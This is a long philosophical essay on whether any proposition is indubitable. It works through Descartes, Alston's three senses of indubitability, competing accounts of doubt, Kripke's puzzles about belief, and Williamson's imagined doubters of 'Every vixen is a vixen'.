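# Is Any Proposition Indubitable?

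## What it means to call a proposition indubitable

An indubitable proposition is one that nobody can doubt. Philosophers have looked for such propositions for centuries, mostly because a belief beyond doubt seems a safe foundation for knowledge, and many thought they had found some. The question is whether there is even one that no possible thinker could doubt, including thinkers who have never lived.

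"Every vixen is a vixen" looks about as safe as a sentence gets. But suppose a sober, sincere man who speaks good English and knows that a vixen is a female fox has spent years thinking about the word "every" and has come to an eccentric theory of how it works. Because of that theory, he isn't sure whether every vixen is a vixen, and when a friend asks him, he won't say yes or no. Most people will think he is wrong, and they may be right. But if he understands the sentence and still doubts what it expresses, then it is possible to doubt that every vixen is a vixen. The man is fictional, but the argument only requires that he be possible. The obvious reply is that he can't really have understood the sentence, and much of the argument about indubitability depends on whether that reply works.

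### Propositions and possible doubters

A proposition is what somebody believes, doubts or asserts. The working definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* is that propositions are the shareable objects of belief and doubt, and the primary bearers of truth and falsity. On the usual view, an English sentence and its French translation express the same proposition. A single sentence can also express different propositions. Smith, in London, sees rain and believes that it is raining. Ramirez, in Madrid, believes that it is raining because he remembers yesterday's forecast, but the sun is out. They would express their beliefs in the same words, but Smith's is true and Ramirez's is false, so they do not believe the same proposition.

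Whether a person can doubt a proposition seems to depend on how they consider it. To adapt an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012), a woman might know her neighbour as Samuel Clemens and admire an author called Mark Twain without realising that they are the same man. On one popular view, "Mark Twain is rich" and "Samuel Clemens is rich" express a single proposition under two guises, where a guise is the sentence or thought under which a person considers a proposition. She could then doubt the proposition under one guise while accepting it under the other, so it matters whether someone who calls something indubitable means the proposition or the words.

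"Indubitable" also means "cannot be doubted", and "cannot" has many senses. You cannot leave the palace because the doors are locked. You cannot castle when your king is in check because the rules forbid it. Nothing can travel faster than light because of the laws of nature. Metaphysical possibility concerns how things could really have been, setting aside locks, rules and, many philosophers would say, even the laws of nature. You could have got up later today, and life might never have begun on earth. Philosophers commonly treat this as the widest kind of real possibility. Clarke-Doane, in *Metaphysical and Absolute Possibility*, quotes several who do, including Saul Kripke, who called metaphysical necessity "necessity in the highest degree".

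Many philosophers follow Kripke in holding that gold necessarily has atomic number 79, since a substance with atomic number 78 wouldn't be gold, however much it looked like it. If they are right, a necessary truth can be open to doubt, because it took chemistry to discover gold's atomic number, and before that a sensible person could have wondered whether it was 79.

A proposition is open to doubt in the metaphysical sense if a creature with a quite different psychology could grasp it and doubt it, even if the limits of human brains make doubting it unthinkable for every human.

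### Descartes' method of doubt

The modern search for indubitable propositions starts with René Descartes's *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641). Descartes wanted a lasting foundation for knowledge, so he withheld assent from any opinion he could find some reason to doubt, as carefully as if it were plainly false. Withholding assent is weaker than disbelieving. He compared himself to a man who fears that some of the apples in his basket are rotten, so he tips them all out, examines each, and puts back only the sound ones.

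Descartes also wanted the reasons for doubt to be as extreme as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Epistemology* explains why by comparing doubt to a bulldozer. Someone testing the ground with a small one can't tell a medium-sized boulder from bedrock, because neither will move. Descartes' most extreme reason for doubt was the evil genius, a powerful deceiver who has given him a mind that errs even when adding two and three. He could raise the same doubt without a deceiver, reasoning that if no all-powerful being made him, then the feebler his origins, the likelier it is that his mind is defective. The doubt rests on the possibility that his mind is flawed, whatever the cause.

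Descartes apparently did not doubt that he had a body, since he wrote that "no sane person has ever seriously doubted" such things. He was looking for a reason for doubt good enough to show that a belief fell short of the knowledge he wanted, whether or not he went on believing it. Two centuries later, the pragmatist Charles Sanders Peirce objected to this approach, urging philosophers not to pretend to doubt "what we do not doubt in our hearts". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Descartes gives a fair reply, that a reason can undermine a person's justification for a belief without removing the belief. But then "Can anyone doubt this?" could mean either "Can anyone be in doubt about this?" or "Can anyone have grounds for doubting this?"

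### Alston's three senses

William Alston sorted this out most usefully in *Varieties of Privileged Access* (1971), which examines the idea that each person knows his own mind in a way that nobody else can. He collected passages from Descartes, Locke, Hume and several later writers, found frequent claims about what a person cannot doubt, and argued that these claims took three forms.

Some of these writers meant that doubt is logically impossible. Norman Malcolm wrote that you can be in doubt about whether I am in pain but I cannot. He took this to be a fact about the "grammar" of the word "pain", meaning that the way people use the word makes it senseless to speak of someone doubting that he is in pain. Others, perhaps including C. I. Lewis, meant that doubt is psychologically impossible. Still others meant that there can be no grounds for doubt. Alston found this normative idea in Sir William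 Hamilton, who argued that a doubt about the existence of consciousness would defeat itself, because the doubt would have to be conscious. Alston took Hamilton's point to be less about what people can feel than about whether such a doubt could have any grounds. A. C. Ewing made both the psychological and the normative claim. He could not help being certain about such things as whether he felt warm, and he added, "I do not think that I ought to be otherwise."

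Alston held that only the absence of any possible grounds for doubt gives a believer an advantage in getting knowledge. Very small children often can't imagine that their parents are wrong, and some religious fanatics can't doubt the tenets of their sect, but this inability is, if anything, a handicap. It would be no advantage even if all humans shared it, since the whole race might have some ingrained weakness in its critical abilities or an irresistible bias in favor of itself. Malcolm's point about grammar doesn't establish an advantage either, because if our language leaves no room for a person who doubts that he is in pain, perhaps our language is ill-advised. But if there can be no grounds for doubting a belief, nobody could ever be justified in rejecting it, and the believer has every right to it.

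The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* (2008) reaches a similar conclusion through a dilemma. Someone who can't doubt a belief either has good reasons for being unable to doubt it or doesn't. If she doesn't, her certainty is merely psychological. If she does, those reasons make the belief certain, and her inability to doubt it adds nothing.

The logical version needs some repair before it fits the man with the vixens. Strictly speaking, a logical impossibility is something that contradicts itself, and "Somebody doubts that every vixen is a vixen" does not contradict itself. It describes a man's state of mind, which may be a foolish one. By that standard hardly anything would be indubitable and the whole question would be over in a line. Malcolm was relying on something more than logic, namely the meaning of "pain", but the way English speakers talk about doubt and pain isn't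 obviously a guide to what could happen to a thinker. It is better to put the claim in terms of metaphysical possibility: a proposition is metaphysically indubitable if no possible thinker who grasps it doubts it. (The words "who grasps it" are there because someone who fails to understand a proposition hasn't got as far as doubting it.)

Metaphysical indubitability is easier to achieve than strict logical indubitability. The gold example suggests that some things are impossible even though their descriptions contain no apparent contradiction, and doubting an elementary truth of logic while understanding it might be one of them. A single possible doubter would refute the claim that a proposition is indubitable in either sense. Alston also distinguishes two other kinds of indubitability. A proposition is psychologically indubitable if human beings, given their psychology, cannot doubt it,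 and normatively indubitable if there can be no good ground for doubting it.

Alston's complaint also applies to the repaired version, metaphysical indubitability. Suppose that nobody could grasp some proposition without believing it. That would be a fact about thinkers, and the proposition might still be false. Getting from the impossibility of doubt to truth would take a further argument. Normative indubitability can also occur without the metaphysical kind. There might be no good ground for doubting that every vixen is a vixen, and someone might still doubt it on bad grounds. So the possibility of a doubter does not show that a proposition lacks normative indubitability, which depends on how good the doubter's reasons are. Whether the mere possibility of his doubt should make anyone else less confident is a separate question.

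### Truth, necessity, infallibility and certainty

Indubitability is easily confused with several other things, of which truth is the easiest to distinguish from it. Suppose a fanatic cannot doubt his sect's teaching that the world will end next Tuesday. If the world does not end then, his belief was false, even though it was psychologically indubitable for him.

Being indubitable is different from being necessary. A necessary proposition is true in every way things could have been, and most philosophers count the truths of mathematics as necessary. On that view, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how far the count of prime numbers can stray from a standard estimate, was necessary all along, but people could reasonably doubt it for 167 years. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that a mathematician working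 with Anthropic's AI model Claude proved it in November 2026. On the common view, either the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, or its negation is also a necessary truth, but for all anyone knows there is no way to find out which. "I exist" is as certain as anything could be for the person who thinks it, but it isn't necessary, because she might never have existed.

An infallible belief is one that nobody can hold falsely. Alston treated normative indubitability as weaker than infallibility, since it rules out any grounds for suspecting a mistake but not the mistake itself. Ewing, for example, saw no self-contradiction in the idea that he might misjudge whether he felt warm, but he still thought his certainty was justified. A belief can also be infallible without being indubitable. Suppose someone comes to believe a difficult theorem through a lucky guess. The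 theorem couldn't have been false, so neither could her belief, yet she may well doubt it a minute later, and given how she came by it she probably should. Her guess is also a problem for Alston's view that a belief with no possibility of error is thereby justified to the highest degree. That view has some plausibility for beliefs about one's own feelings, but it looks wrong for lucky guesses in mathematics.

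The word "certainty" has at least two uses. Klein (1998), in *Certainty*, distinguishes a person who is certain, in that she believes something without any doubts, from a proposition that is certain for her, in that she has full warrant for it and there are no legitimate grounds to doubt it. A person can be certain of a proposition that isn't certain for her. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty*, John can be certain that it is raining in Paris when he has no reason to think so and the streets are dry. Someone who has no doubts may still be able to doubt, since John may start to doubt that it is raining when he sees a weather report.

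Being unable to give up a belief is different again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on certainty has a mother who cannot let go of her conviction that her son is innocent of a gruesome murder, and who is nevertheless in torment over whether he did it. Her belief won't budge, and she doubts it. (Someone might object that she can't really do both at once, which depends on what the state of doubting consists in.)

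### Indubitable for whom?

Alston remarks that he can normally tell whether he feels elated, while someone else may be unsure. So if a proposition is indubitable only when no possible thinker can doubt it, "Alston feels elated" isn't indubitable, and neither is any other report of a feeling. The same goes for "I exist", at least if I use it to express a proposition about a particular person, since strangers can doubt whether that person exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Descartes makes the point with "Icarus thinks", which isn't unshakably certain for anyone but Icarus. If I put the claim in the past tense, even I can doubt it, because my memory of thinking last Tuesday could be part of a dream.

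Whether a person can doubt a belief also depends on whether they are attending to it, so it can change from one moment to the next. Descartes found that he couldn't doubt that two and three make five while he was thinking about it clearly, but that once his mind had moved on he could, on the general ground that his faculties might be defective.

Anyone who calls a proposition indubitable should say for whom and when. The most modest claim is that it is indubitable for me, now, while I attend to it. A stronger claim is that it is indubitable for any human being, and the strongest is that it is indubitable for any possible thinker. These claims can also be combined, and one important combination is that no possible thinker can doubt a certain thing about herself while she attends to it.

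The usual candidates fall into three groups. Elementary truths of logic, such as "Every vixen is a vixen", must meet the strictest standard, because it does not matter who is thinking them. The thoughts "I am thinking" and "I exist" need only be indubitable to a thinker considering her own case, and they have the unusual advantage that thinking them seems to be enough to make them true. Reports of present experience, such as "I feel warm" or "I seem to see a light", also concern only the speaker at the moment she makes them, but they describe what her experience is like, and people can apparently get descriptions wrong.

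## What it takes to doubt a proposition

A mother who can't give up her belief in her son's innocence, but still torments herself over whether he committed a murder, seems to believe something and doubt it at the same time. Whether this is possible depends on what doubt is. The nature of doubt also matters to whether any proposition is indubitable, because the less it takes to doubt something, the easier it is to come up with a possible thinker who doubts it.

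### Believing and doubting at once

Salmon (1995), in *Being of Two Minds*, begins by stipulating that to doubt a proposition is either to disbelieve it or to suspend judgment about it. Disbelieving it means believing its negation, and suspending judgment means neither believing nor disbelieving it. So Ralph can doubt that a man called Ortcutt is a spy just by having no opinion about it, without thinking it unlikely. Salmon admits that this use of "doubt" departs from ordinary English.

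This definition implies that everybody either believes or doubts every proposition, since anyone who doesn't believe it either disbelieves it or has no view. Taken literally, that means a newborn baby doubts quantum mechanics. Salmon doesn't mind this much, and the definition can easily be limited to propositions the person grasps. The definition also implies that nobody can believe a proposition while suspending judgment about it, because suspending judgment includes not believing. So anyone who both believes and doubts a proposition must also disbelieve it, and therefore holds contradictory beliefs. If nobody ever holds contradictory beliefs, then doubting a proposition is just not believing it.

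On this definition, the mother doubts her son's innocence only if she believes both that he is innocent and that he is guilty. But she fears that he did it without having concluded that he did. One could accept the definition and say that she is merely frightened, not in doubt. *Doubt and suspension* (Guilielmo 2025) defends the view that being in doubt and suspending judgment do not differ substantially, and on that view too she would not be in doubt while she still believed him innocent.

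But Moon points out in *The Nature of Doubt and a New Puzzle about Belief* that "doubt" has a weaker use. "Ann believes that the train will be late and doubts that it will" sounds contradictory, but "Ann believes that the train will be late, though she has some doubt about it" sounds fine. The verb usually expresses enough doubt to exclude belief, whereas a person can have a little doubt about something she believes.

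The obvious way to allow for a little doubt is to define doubt in terms of credence, a person's degree of confidence measured from 0 to 1. A person has some doubt about a proposition if she has an attitude towards it and her credence in it is below 1. The mother might be 0.9 confident that her son is innocent, which would explain why she believes it and is still tormented.

Moon thinks this definition counts people as doubting when they don't. A teacher walks into a classroom on an ordinary day and sees, without reflecting, that attendance is good and that the class clown is there. The teacher doubts neither of these things but isn't fully confident of them, because calling the roll and finding the best attendance of the term would make the teacher more confident. Moon also mentions a betting test from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who held that giving a hypothesis probability 1 means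 being ready to stake your life on it for a petty benefit. Few teachers would do that for the class clown's presence, so by this test they aren't fully confident of it.

A defender of the credence definition can say that the teacher does have some doubt, but so little that nobody would mention it, just as people say there is no lemonade left when a few drops remain in the glass. Moon answers that "there is absolutely no lemonade left, not even a tiny bit" is false in that case, while "the teacher had absolutely no doubt" still seems true. People who are used to thinking in probabilities may not agree that the second sentence seems true. In Moon's better argument, the clown says with a straight face that he is really the clown's twin brother from out of town. The teacher may now have some doubt, and it seems to be new rather than an old doubt that the teacher has just noticed.

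On Moon's own account, to have some doubt about a proposition is, roughly, to believe that you might be wrong about it. Here "might" means that your information leaves the possibility open. Someone who leaves the house and thinks "I might have left the stove on" goes back to check. They would have no reason to go back if they thought only that the stove could have been on if things had gone differently. The mother has some doubt because she believes that her son might have done it. The teacher has no doubt until the talk of a twin, because the teacher hasn't yet formed the belief that the clown might be absent.

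An epistemologist may grant that an evil demon might be deceiving him and that he might have no hands, yet say he hasn't the slightest doubt that he has hands. Moon therefore amends the rough version to require that the person not regard the possibility of error as insignificant. Even a tiny probability can be significant in this sense, which is why people keep their lottery tickets. It's hard to say which possibilities a person regards as insignificant without first asking what he doubts. Moon allows that the account may be circular but still thinks it is illuminating.

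Doubting can also be an action. *Deferring to Doubt* (Schoenfield 2022) describes doubting a belief as setting it aside for a while and asking what we would think without it. We may then give up the belief, or we may see that from this perspective we ought to give it up, but keep it anyway. The mother could go through the prosecution's evidence as a juror would, see that a juror would convict, and still believe in her son.

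Moon's account fits the mother best, but the kind of doubt it describes is too weak to test for indubitability. If credence below 1 were enough, an over-cautious thinker who never put more than 0.999 on anything would have some doubt about every proposition she considered. Anyone who thinks "Every vixen is a vixen" is beyond doubt would object, with some justification, that she still believes it. The better test is a thinker who considers a proposition, thinks it might well be false, and withholds assent. That thinker doubts it on Salmon's definition, the credence definition and Moon's. The man with the eccentric theory of "every" doubts in this way, if his doubt is genuine.

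### Peirce on pretended doubt

Peirce thought that philosophers' doubts often weren't genuine. In *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities* (1868), he argued that nobody can begin philosophy by doubting everything, as Descartes had proposed. We have to begin with the prejudices we have, and a maxim won't dispel them, because they are "things which it does not occur to us can be questioned". Someone who follows Descartes' method will deceive himself for a while and then formally take back all the beliefs he had formally given up. Peirce compared this to travelling to Constantinople by way of the North Pole. He allowed that people come to doubt things in the course of their studies, but then they have "a positive reason".

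In *What Pragmatism Is*, Peirce (1905) mocked the philosopher who tells us to begin by doubting everything, as though doubting were "as easy as lying". He held that writing down that you doubt something is not the same as doubting it. On his account, a belief is a lasting, mostly unconscious habit of mind that continues undisturbed until some surprise begins to break it up. Doubt is the loss of such a habit, an unsettled condition that ends when a new habit takes over. If he is right, we cannot doubt a proposition just by deciding to, any more than we can lose a habit by announcing that we have lost it.

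A habit shows in what people do. Peirce's 1872 manuscript *Of the Difference between Doubt & Belief* gives the example of the Assassins, followers of the Old Man of the Mountain, who rushed to their deaths at his command because they believed obedience would bring them everlasting happiness. They would not have done it if they had doubted him.

Freitag and Zinke (2026) argue in *Suspension and Scepticism* that Descartes's method requires only that a person refrain from both belief and disbelief, not that they take up a positive attitude of suspended judgment. If so, Peirce was wrong to look for felt uncertainty in Descartes, whose method didn't need it. Peirce could reply that people can't refrain from belief at will either, because they can't set aside assumptions they have never noticed.

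Someone who really doubted "Every vixen is a vixen" would have to withhold assent even when a friend asked him in private and he had nothing to gain by being difficult. The doubt would also have to affect his reasoning. He would not accept a conclusion on the strength of a proof that used "Every vixen is a vixen" as a step, and he would try to avoid such steps in his own arguments. A person who merely says that he doubts it would go on relying on it outside the seminar.

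Someone who doubts a proposition should also bet accordingly. Suppose he is offered a bet that wins him a penny if every vixen is a vixen and loses him his house if not. A person with credence 1 should accept, since it looks like a free penny, and the doubter should refuse. I wouldn't put much weight on this test, though, because people turn down bets when they dislike gambling, and no observation could settle this one. Jeffrey limited the idea to hypotheses that people can bet on. Refusing assent and reasoning accordingly are better evidence of doubt.

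Peirce's complaint doesn't apply to the man with the theory, who came to his doubt through his studies and has a positive reason for it, even if a bad one. The philosopher who describes him doesn't have to share his doubt. But the description must include his reasons and his conduct, because merely stating that he doubted it is not much better than the doubt on paper that Peirce complained about.

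### What the doubter doubts

Philosophers disagree about what propositions are, and this affects who counts as doubting which proposition.

One view is that a proposition is a structure made up of the objects and properties it is about. "Cicero was lazy" expresses a proposition made up of the man Cicero and the property of being lazy. This view fits naturally with John Stuart Mill's idea that a name simply stands for its bearer. Cicero was also called Tully, so "Tully was lazy" expresses the same proposition. Kripke (1979) points out in *A Puzzle About Belief* that "Cicero admired Tully" should then express the same proposition as "Cicero admired Cicero".

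Gottlob Frege held that a proposition, which he called a thought, is made up of senses, where the sense of a name is a way of picking out its bearer. On this view, Tom, a competent English speaker, can accept "Tully denounced Catiline" and reject "Cicero denounced Catiline" because the two sentences express different thoughts. Kripke objects that most people don't attach different senses to the two names. Asked who Cicero was, they would say "a famous Roman orator", and they would say the same about Tully if they had heard of him. Many people can say no more about either Richard Feynman or Murray Gell-Mann than that he was a leading physicist, but they can still wonder whether Feynman and Gell-Mann were the same man.

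Robert Stalnaker has defended a third view, on which a proposition is a set of possible worlds, where a possible world is a complete way things could have been. The proposition that it is raining in Madrid is the set of worlds in which it is raining in Madrid. This view is simple, and it is useful because it explains propositions without referring to words. But it implies that all necessary truths are the same proposition, since each is true in every possible world.

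Fermat's last theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles completed the proof in 1994. In 1990 a careful mathematician could consider the claim, know that nobody had proved it, and decline to say whether it was true. But the theorem is a necessary truth, so it is true in every possible world, as is "Every vixen is a vixen." If a proposition is the set of possible worlds in which it is true, then all necessary truths are the same proposition. The mathematician who doubted Fermat's last theorem therefore doubted that every vixen is a vixen, although he would have denied it.

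If this argument is sound, thousands of real people have doubted the one necessary proposition, so no necessary truth is indubitable, and we don't have to imagine an eccentric to show it. Only contingent candidates such as "I exist" would be left.

Many philosophers would say that the argument refutes the possible-worlds view instead. Fermat's last theorem is about numbers, "Every vixen is a vixen" is about foxes, and it seems obvious that the mathematician doubted the first and believed the second. People who take propositions to be structures, or Fregean thoughts, can accept this.

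Stalnaker replies that the mathematician's doubt was really about words. He didn't know whether a certain sentence expressed the necessary truth, and which proposition a sentence expresses is contingent. On this reply, nobody doubts the necessary proposition itself. The reply fits the usual way of modelling belief in terms of worlds, on which you believe whatever is true in every world compatible with your beliefs. A necessary proposition is true in all of them, so everybody believes it automatically. The possible-worlds view can thus lead to the conclusion that every necessary truth is beyond doubt, or that none is. But Stalnaker's reply seems forced as an account of mathematics, since a mathematician who works on Fermat's last theorem for years seems to be wondering about numbers rather than sentences.

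### Whether doubt under one guise is enough

We can keep the possible-worlds view and still describe the mathematician sensibly by saying that he doubted the necessary proposition under one guise, as a claim about sums of powers, and believed it under another, as a claim about vixens. But Salmon's original definitions rule this out, because they imply that nobody can believe a proposition while suspending judgment about it.

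Salmon abandoned those definitions for reasons unrelated to possible worlds. Kripke described a Frenchman, Pierre, who hears about a city called "Londres" and sincerely assents to "Londres est jolie". Pierre then moves to an ugly part of London, picks up English from his neighbours without translation, and sincerely dissents from "London is pretty". He never realises that Londres and London are the same city. So he seems both to believe and to disbelieve that London is pretty, though he has made no mistake in logic. Salmon adds that Pierre picks up Italian in the same way, takes "Londra" to name a third city, and has no opinion about whether it is pretty. Pierre now believes, disbelieves and suspends judgment about the same proposition.

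Salmon's solution is to treat belief as involving three things, a person A, a proposition p and a way x of taking the proposition, which is what others call a guise. He writes BEL(A, p, x) when A is disposed to assent inwardly to p, taking it in way x. The other notions are then easy to define:

- A believes p if there is some way x in which A takes p such that BEL(A, p, x).
- A withholds belief from p if there is some way x in which A takes p such that BEL(A, p, x) does not hold.

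A person can both believe a proposition and withhold belief from it, since the guises may differ. Salmon redefines suspending judgment as withholding belief, under a single guise, from both the proposition and its negation. He also replaces the rule that nobody holds contradictory beliefs with a weaker one, that nobody assents to a proposition under one guise and to its negation under the matching guise. Pierre obeys the weaker rule. With two further assumptions about how people grasp negations, Salmon proves that a person doubts a proposition exactly when he withholds belief from it, which takes only one guise. So on Salmon's account, if "Every vixen is a vixen" and Fermat's last theorem express one proposition, the mathematician of 1990 both doubted and believed it.

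Not everyone would report his state of mind that way. Stephen Schiffer, and Mark Crimmins and John Perry, have defended the view that a remark like "Pierre believes that London is pretty" contains an unspoken reference to a particular guise. On that view the remark can be true in a conversation about what Pierre heard in France and false in a conversation about his present neighbourhood. "Did the mathematician doubt the necessary proposition?" would then have no answer until the conversation settled which guise was meant. Salmon objects that such remarks can't change from true to false while Pierre's opinions stay the same. He also points to a simple inference: Pierre believes everything Jean-Paul says about London, Jean-Paul says that London is pretty, so Pierre believes that London is pretty. The conclusion would not follow if it included information about how Pierre takes the proposition.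 Someone could accept these arguments about how belief reports work in English and still think that guises are what matter when we ask whether anything is indubitable.

Requiring a doubter instead to withhold assent under every guise he has leads to an absurd result. By this standard, the mathematician didn't doubt the necessary proposition, because he accepted it as a claim about vixens. To doubt it, a thinker would have to withhold assent from every necessary truth he understood, and it is hard to imagine how he could think at all. The proposition might well be indubitable by this standard, but then so was Fermat's last theorem in 1990, when it was still unproved. On the possible-worlds view, then, whether any necessary truth is indubitable depends on a choice about guises, and we learn little about the vixen claim in particular from either choice.

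### Furze, gorse and Paderewski

The trouble also arises without the possible-worlds view. Kripke imagines an English speaker who learns the words "furze" and "gorse" on separate occasions and wonders whether they stand for the same plant or for two similar ones. Both words name the same spiny shrub, and people normally treat them as synonyms. He withholds assent from "All furze is gorse". If synonyms contribute the same thing to a proposition, that sentence expresses the same proposition as "All furze is furze", a truth of the same form as "Every vixen is a vixen". He then doubts an elementary logical truth because he knows too little about shrubs, without holding any odd theory of "all". A Fregean who thinks that synonyms share a sense has to accept this too. Kripke was wary of drawing conclusions from such cases, where our ordinary ways of reporting beliefs come under great strain, "perhaps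 to the point of breakdown".

Someone can accept a proposition under one guise and doubt it under another even when the same sentence expresses it both times, so naming the sentence isn't always enough to identify the guise. Kripke gives an example. A man learns that someone called Paderewski was a famous pianist, and he agrees that Paderewski had musical talent. Later he hears about Paderewski the Polish nationalist leader and prime minister. Because he doubts that politicians are musical, he concludes that this is a different man with the same name, and he agrees that Paderewski had no musical talent. In fact there was only one Paderewski. The man uses one name in one language, but he understands it in two ways without realising that both are ways of thinking about the same person. If you asked him "Was Paderewski Paderewski?", meaning the pianist and the prime minister, he would say no.

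The same thing could happen with vixens. Someone might learn the word "vixen" from a gamekeeper, come across it again in a book, and think the book is about a different animal. He could then doubt that every vixen is a vixen, taking the first "vixen" from the gamekeeper and the second from the book. His doubt would be real, since he would refuse assent and reason accordingly. But people who think "Every vixen is a vixen" is indubitable mean that you can't doubt it when you take the word the same way both times, and he hasn't taken it the same way.

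A fair test therefore has to state the guise under which the doubter considers the proposition. That includes which sentence or thought he is considering, what its words mean, and that he takes a repeated word in the same way each time. This excludes doubts that come from failing to recognise the same thing twice, and it stops a doubt about Fermat's last theorem from counting as a doubt that every vixen is a vixen. It also gives the question a definite answer, because a person considering a proposition under a single guise at a single time either assents to it or doesn't. Timothy Williamson's two imagined doubters, Peter and Stephen, have to meet this condition for the sentence "Every vixen is a vixen". So does anyone who claims to doubt "I am thinking", since Descartes' neighbours could always doubt the same proposition under the guise "Descartes thinks".

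## Williamson's case: doubting that every vixen is a vixen

Timothy Williamson's test case in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007) is "Every vixen is a vixen", which is about as simple as a logical truth containing "every" can be. If understanding a sentence ever compels people to accept it, understanding this one should.

The sentence has a short proof that starts from no assumptions:

1. Take anything you like and call it *a*.
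2. Suppose that *a* is a vixen.
3. Then *a* is a vixen.
4. So, if *a* is a vixen, *a* is a vixen.
5. Since *a* could have been anything, everything is such that, if it is a vixen, it is a vixen.
6. In other words, every vixen is a vixen.

Line 3 only repeats line 2, and line 4 makes the supposition the "if" clause of a conditional. The proof doesn't depend on any fact about foxes, so the same six lines would show that every spanner is a spanner.

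"Every vixen is a female fox" is easier to doubt than "Every vixen is a vixen". The University of Notre Dame's course notes on Williamson's argument, *Is anything knowable on the basis of understanding alone?* (2011), include his example of a speaker who believes that some immature male foxes are vixens too. His neighbours could truly report that he thinks some vixens are male, so he still seems to be using their word. This kind of mistake doesn't undermine "Every vixen is a vixen", because the speaker has the same belief about what vixens are each time the word appears.

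### Understanding-assent links

An understanding-assent link is a claim that nobody can understand a certain sentence without accepting it. Williamson distinguishes a version for sentences from a version for thoughts:

- Necessarily, whoever understands the sentence "Every vixen is a vixen" assents to it.
- Necessarily, whoever grasps the thought that every vixen is a vixen assents to it.

A Finn who knows no English doesn't understand the sentence, but she can have the thought. The version for thoughts therefore covers speakers of every language, and it is the one that would make the proposition metaphysically indubitable. The Notre Dame notes follow Williamson in treating the two versions as either both true or both false. This is plausible, since a person who understands the sentence has the thought whenever he considers what the sentence means.

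"Assents" has to mean accepting the sentence on considering it. If it meant saying yes at every moment, a sleeping English speaker would be a counterexample to the link. "Necessarily" makes the claim much stronger than a generalisation about the people who happen to exist. *Is Understanding Epistemic in Nature?* calls such a link "strict", and describes a two-way form on which a person understands if and only if he assents. The direction from assent to understanding is doubtful, because a schoolboy can assent to a sentence on his teacher's authority without understanding it, but indubitability doesn't depend on that direction.

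Many philosophers have wanted links like these because they seem to explain how people can know some things without observation, a long-standing difficulty for empiricists, who trace knowledge to experience. If understanding a sentence is enough for accepting it, and perhaps for knowing it, there is no need for a special faculty of logical insight. The links would also let logicians easily dismiss anyone who rejected a basic truth, on the grounds that he didn't know what his words meant.

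Not every sentence that seems true by definition is a good candidate for an understanding-assent link. Suppose we introduce the word "true" by stipulating that every sentence of the following form holds: S is true if and only if T, where S names a sentence and T is that sentence. Let "Sentence 1" name the sentence "Sentence 1 is not true". It follows that Sentence 1 is true if and only if Sentence 1 is not true, which is a contradiction. "Every vixen is a vixen" doesn't have this problem, so a defender of such links does better to rely on it.

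### Peter, who thinks there are no foxes

Peter believes that "Every F is a G" is true only if there is at least one F. This view has some plausibility. If a childless man says that all his children are asleep, he has said something odd, and Peter thinks it is false. Most modern logicians count it as true, because the man has no child who is awake. But traditional logic, following Aristotle, allowed the inference from "Every F is a G" to "Some F is a G", which fails on the modern reading when there are no Fs.

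Peter also believes, because of a conspiracy theory, that there are no foxes. He knows that a vixen would have to be a fox, so he thinks there are no vixens. On his theory of "every", it follows that "Every vixen is a vixen" is false.

Peter doubts that every vixen is a vixen because he holds two beliefs, and he needs both. The first is that "Every F is a G" means "There is at least one F, and nothing is an F without being a G." If we put "vixen" for both letters, the second half is trivial, so the sentence amounts to "There is at least one vixen." The second is a conspiracy theory that there are no foxes. Someone who shared his theory of "every" but believed in foxes would accept the sentence. So would someone who believed the conspiracy theory but reasoned as modern logicians do, because they count the sentence as a logical truth even if there are no vixens.

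He can accept the whole proof except line 6. His theory of "every" lets him accept line 5, that everything is such that, if it is a vixen, it is a vixen, because there are plenty of things in the world. He rejects line 6 because he denies that it restates line 5.

A milder Peter might think that "Every F is a G" presupposes, rather than asserts, that there are Fs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Valued Logic* illustrates this idea, which goes back to Frege and P. F. Strawson, with the sentence "Mary has stopped smoking". If Mary never smoked, both that sentence and "Mary hasn't stopped smoking" seem neither true nor false. The milder Peter would say that "Every vixen is a vixen" is also neither true nor false, and he wouldn't assent to it either.

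### Stephen and the borderline ancestors

Stephen accepts that foxes exist, but he is troubled by the vagueness of "vixen". If you trace a living vixen's maternal line back many millions of years, you come to an animal that wasn't a fox of any kind. It is hard to believe that a mother who wasn't a vixen ever gave birth to a daughter who was. But if the mother of a vixen is always a vixen, then the remote ancestor was a vixen too, which is absurd. This is a version of the sorites paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with the word "old" and a line of people from a ninety-year-old to a newborn, each born a nanosecond after the last.

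Stephen's solution is that some animals in the line are borderline cases, and that "This is a vixen", said of one of them, is neither true nor false (a truth-value gap). Michael Tye and Hartry Field, among others, have defended theories of vagueness that, like Stephen's view so far, allow for a status between definite truth and definite falsity.

He now needs rules for longer sentences with gappy parts, and he takes them from the logician S. C. Kleene, who devised them in the 1930s for reasoning about computations that may never produce an output. In these rules, 1 stands for true, 0 for false and 1/2 for neither. "Not A" has the value 1 minus the value of A. "A or B" has the larger of its parts' values, and "A and B" has the smaller. Stephen takes "If A, then B" to mean "Not A, or B", so its value is

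max(1 − A, B).

He reads "Every vixen is a vixen" as line 5 of the proof. On this reading, it works like a very long "and" sentence with one clause for each thing in the world, so its value is the lowest value of any clause. Three clauses are enough to show what happens.

| The thing, *x* | Value of "*x* is a vixen" | Value of "If *x* is a vixen, *x* is a vixen" |
|---|---|---|
| A living vixen | 1 | max(0, 1) = 1 |
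| A brick | 0 | max(1, 0) = 1 |
| A borderline ancestor | 1/2 | max(1/2, 1/2) = 1/2 |

The lowest value is 1/2, so for Stephen "Every vixen is a vixen" is not true. It can't be false either, because the larger of 1 − A and A is never less than 1/2. Stephen therefore assents to neither the sentence nor its negation, while Peter believes the negation.

Stephen doesn't meet the test for genuine doubt as stated, because he doesn't think that the proposition might well be false. But that requirement was meant to exclude people who are merely over-cautious, and Stephen is convinced that the sentence isn't true. We can replace "false" with "untrue" without harming the test.

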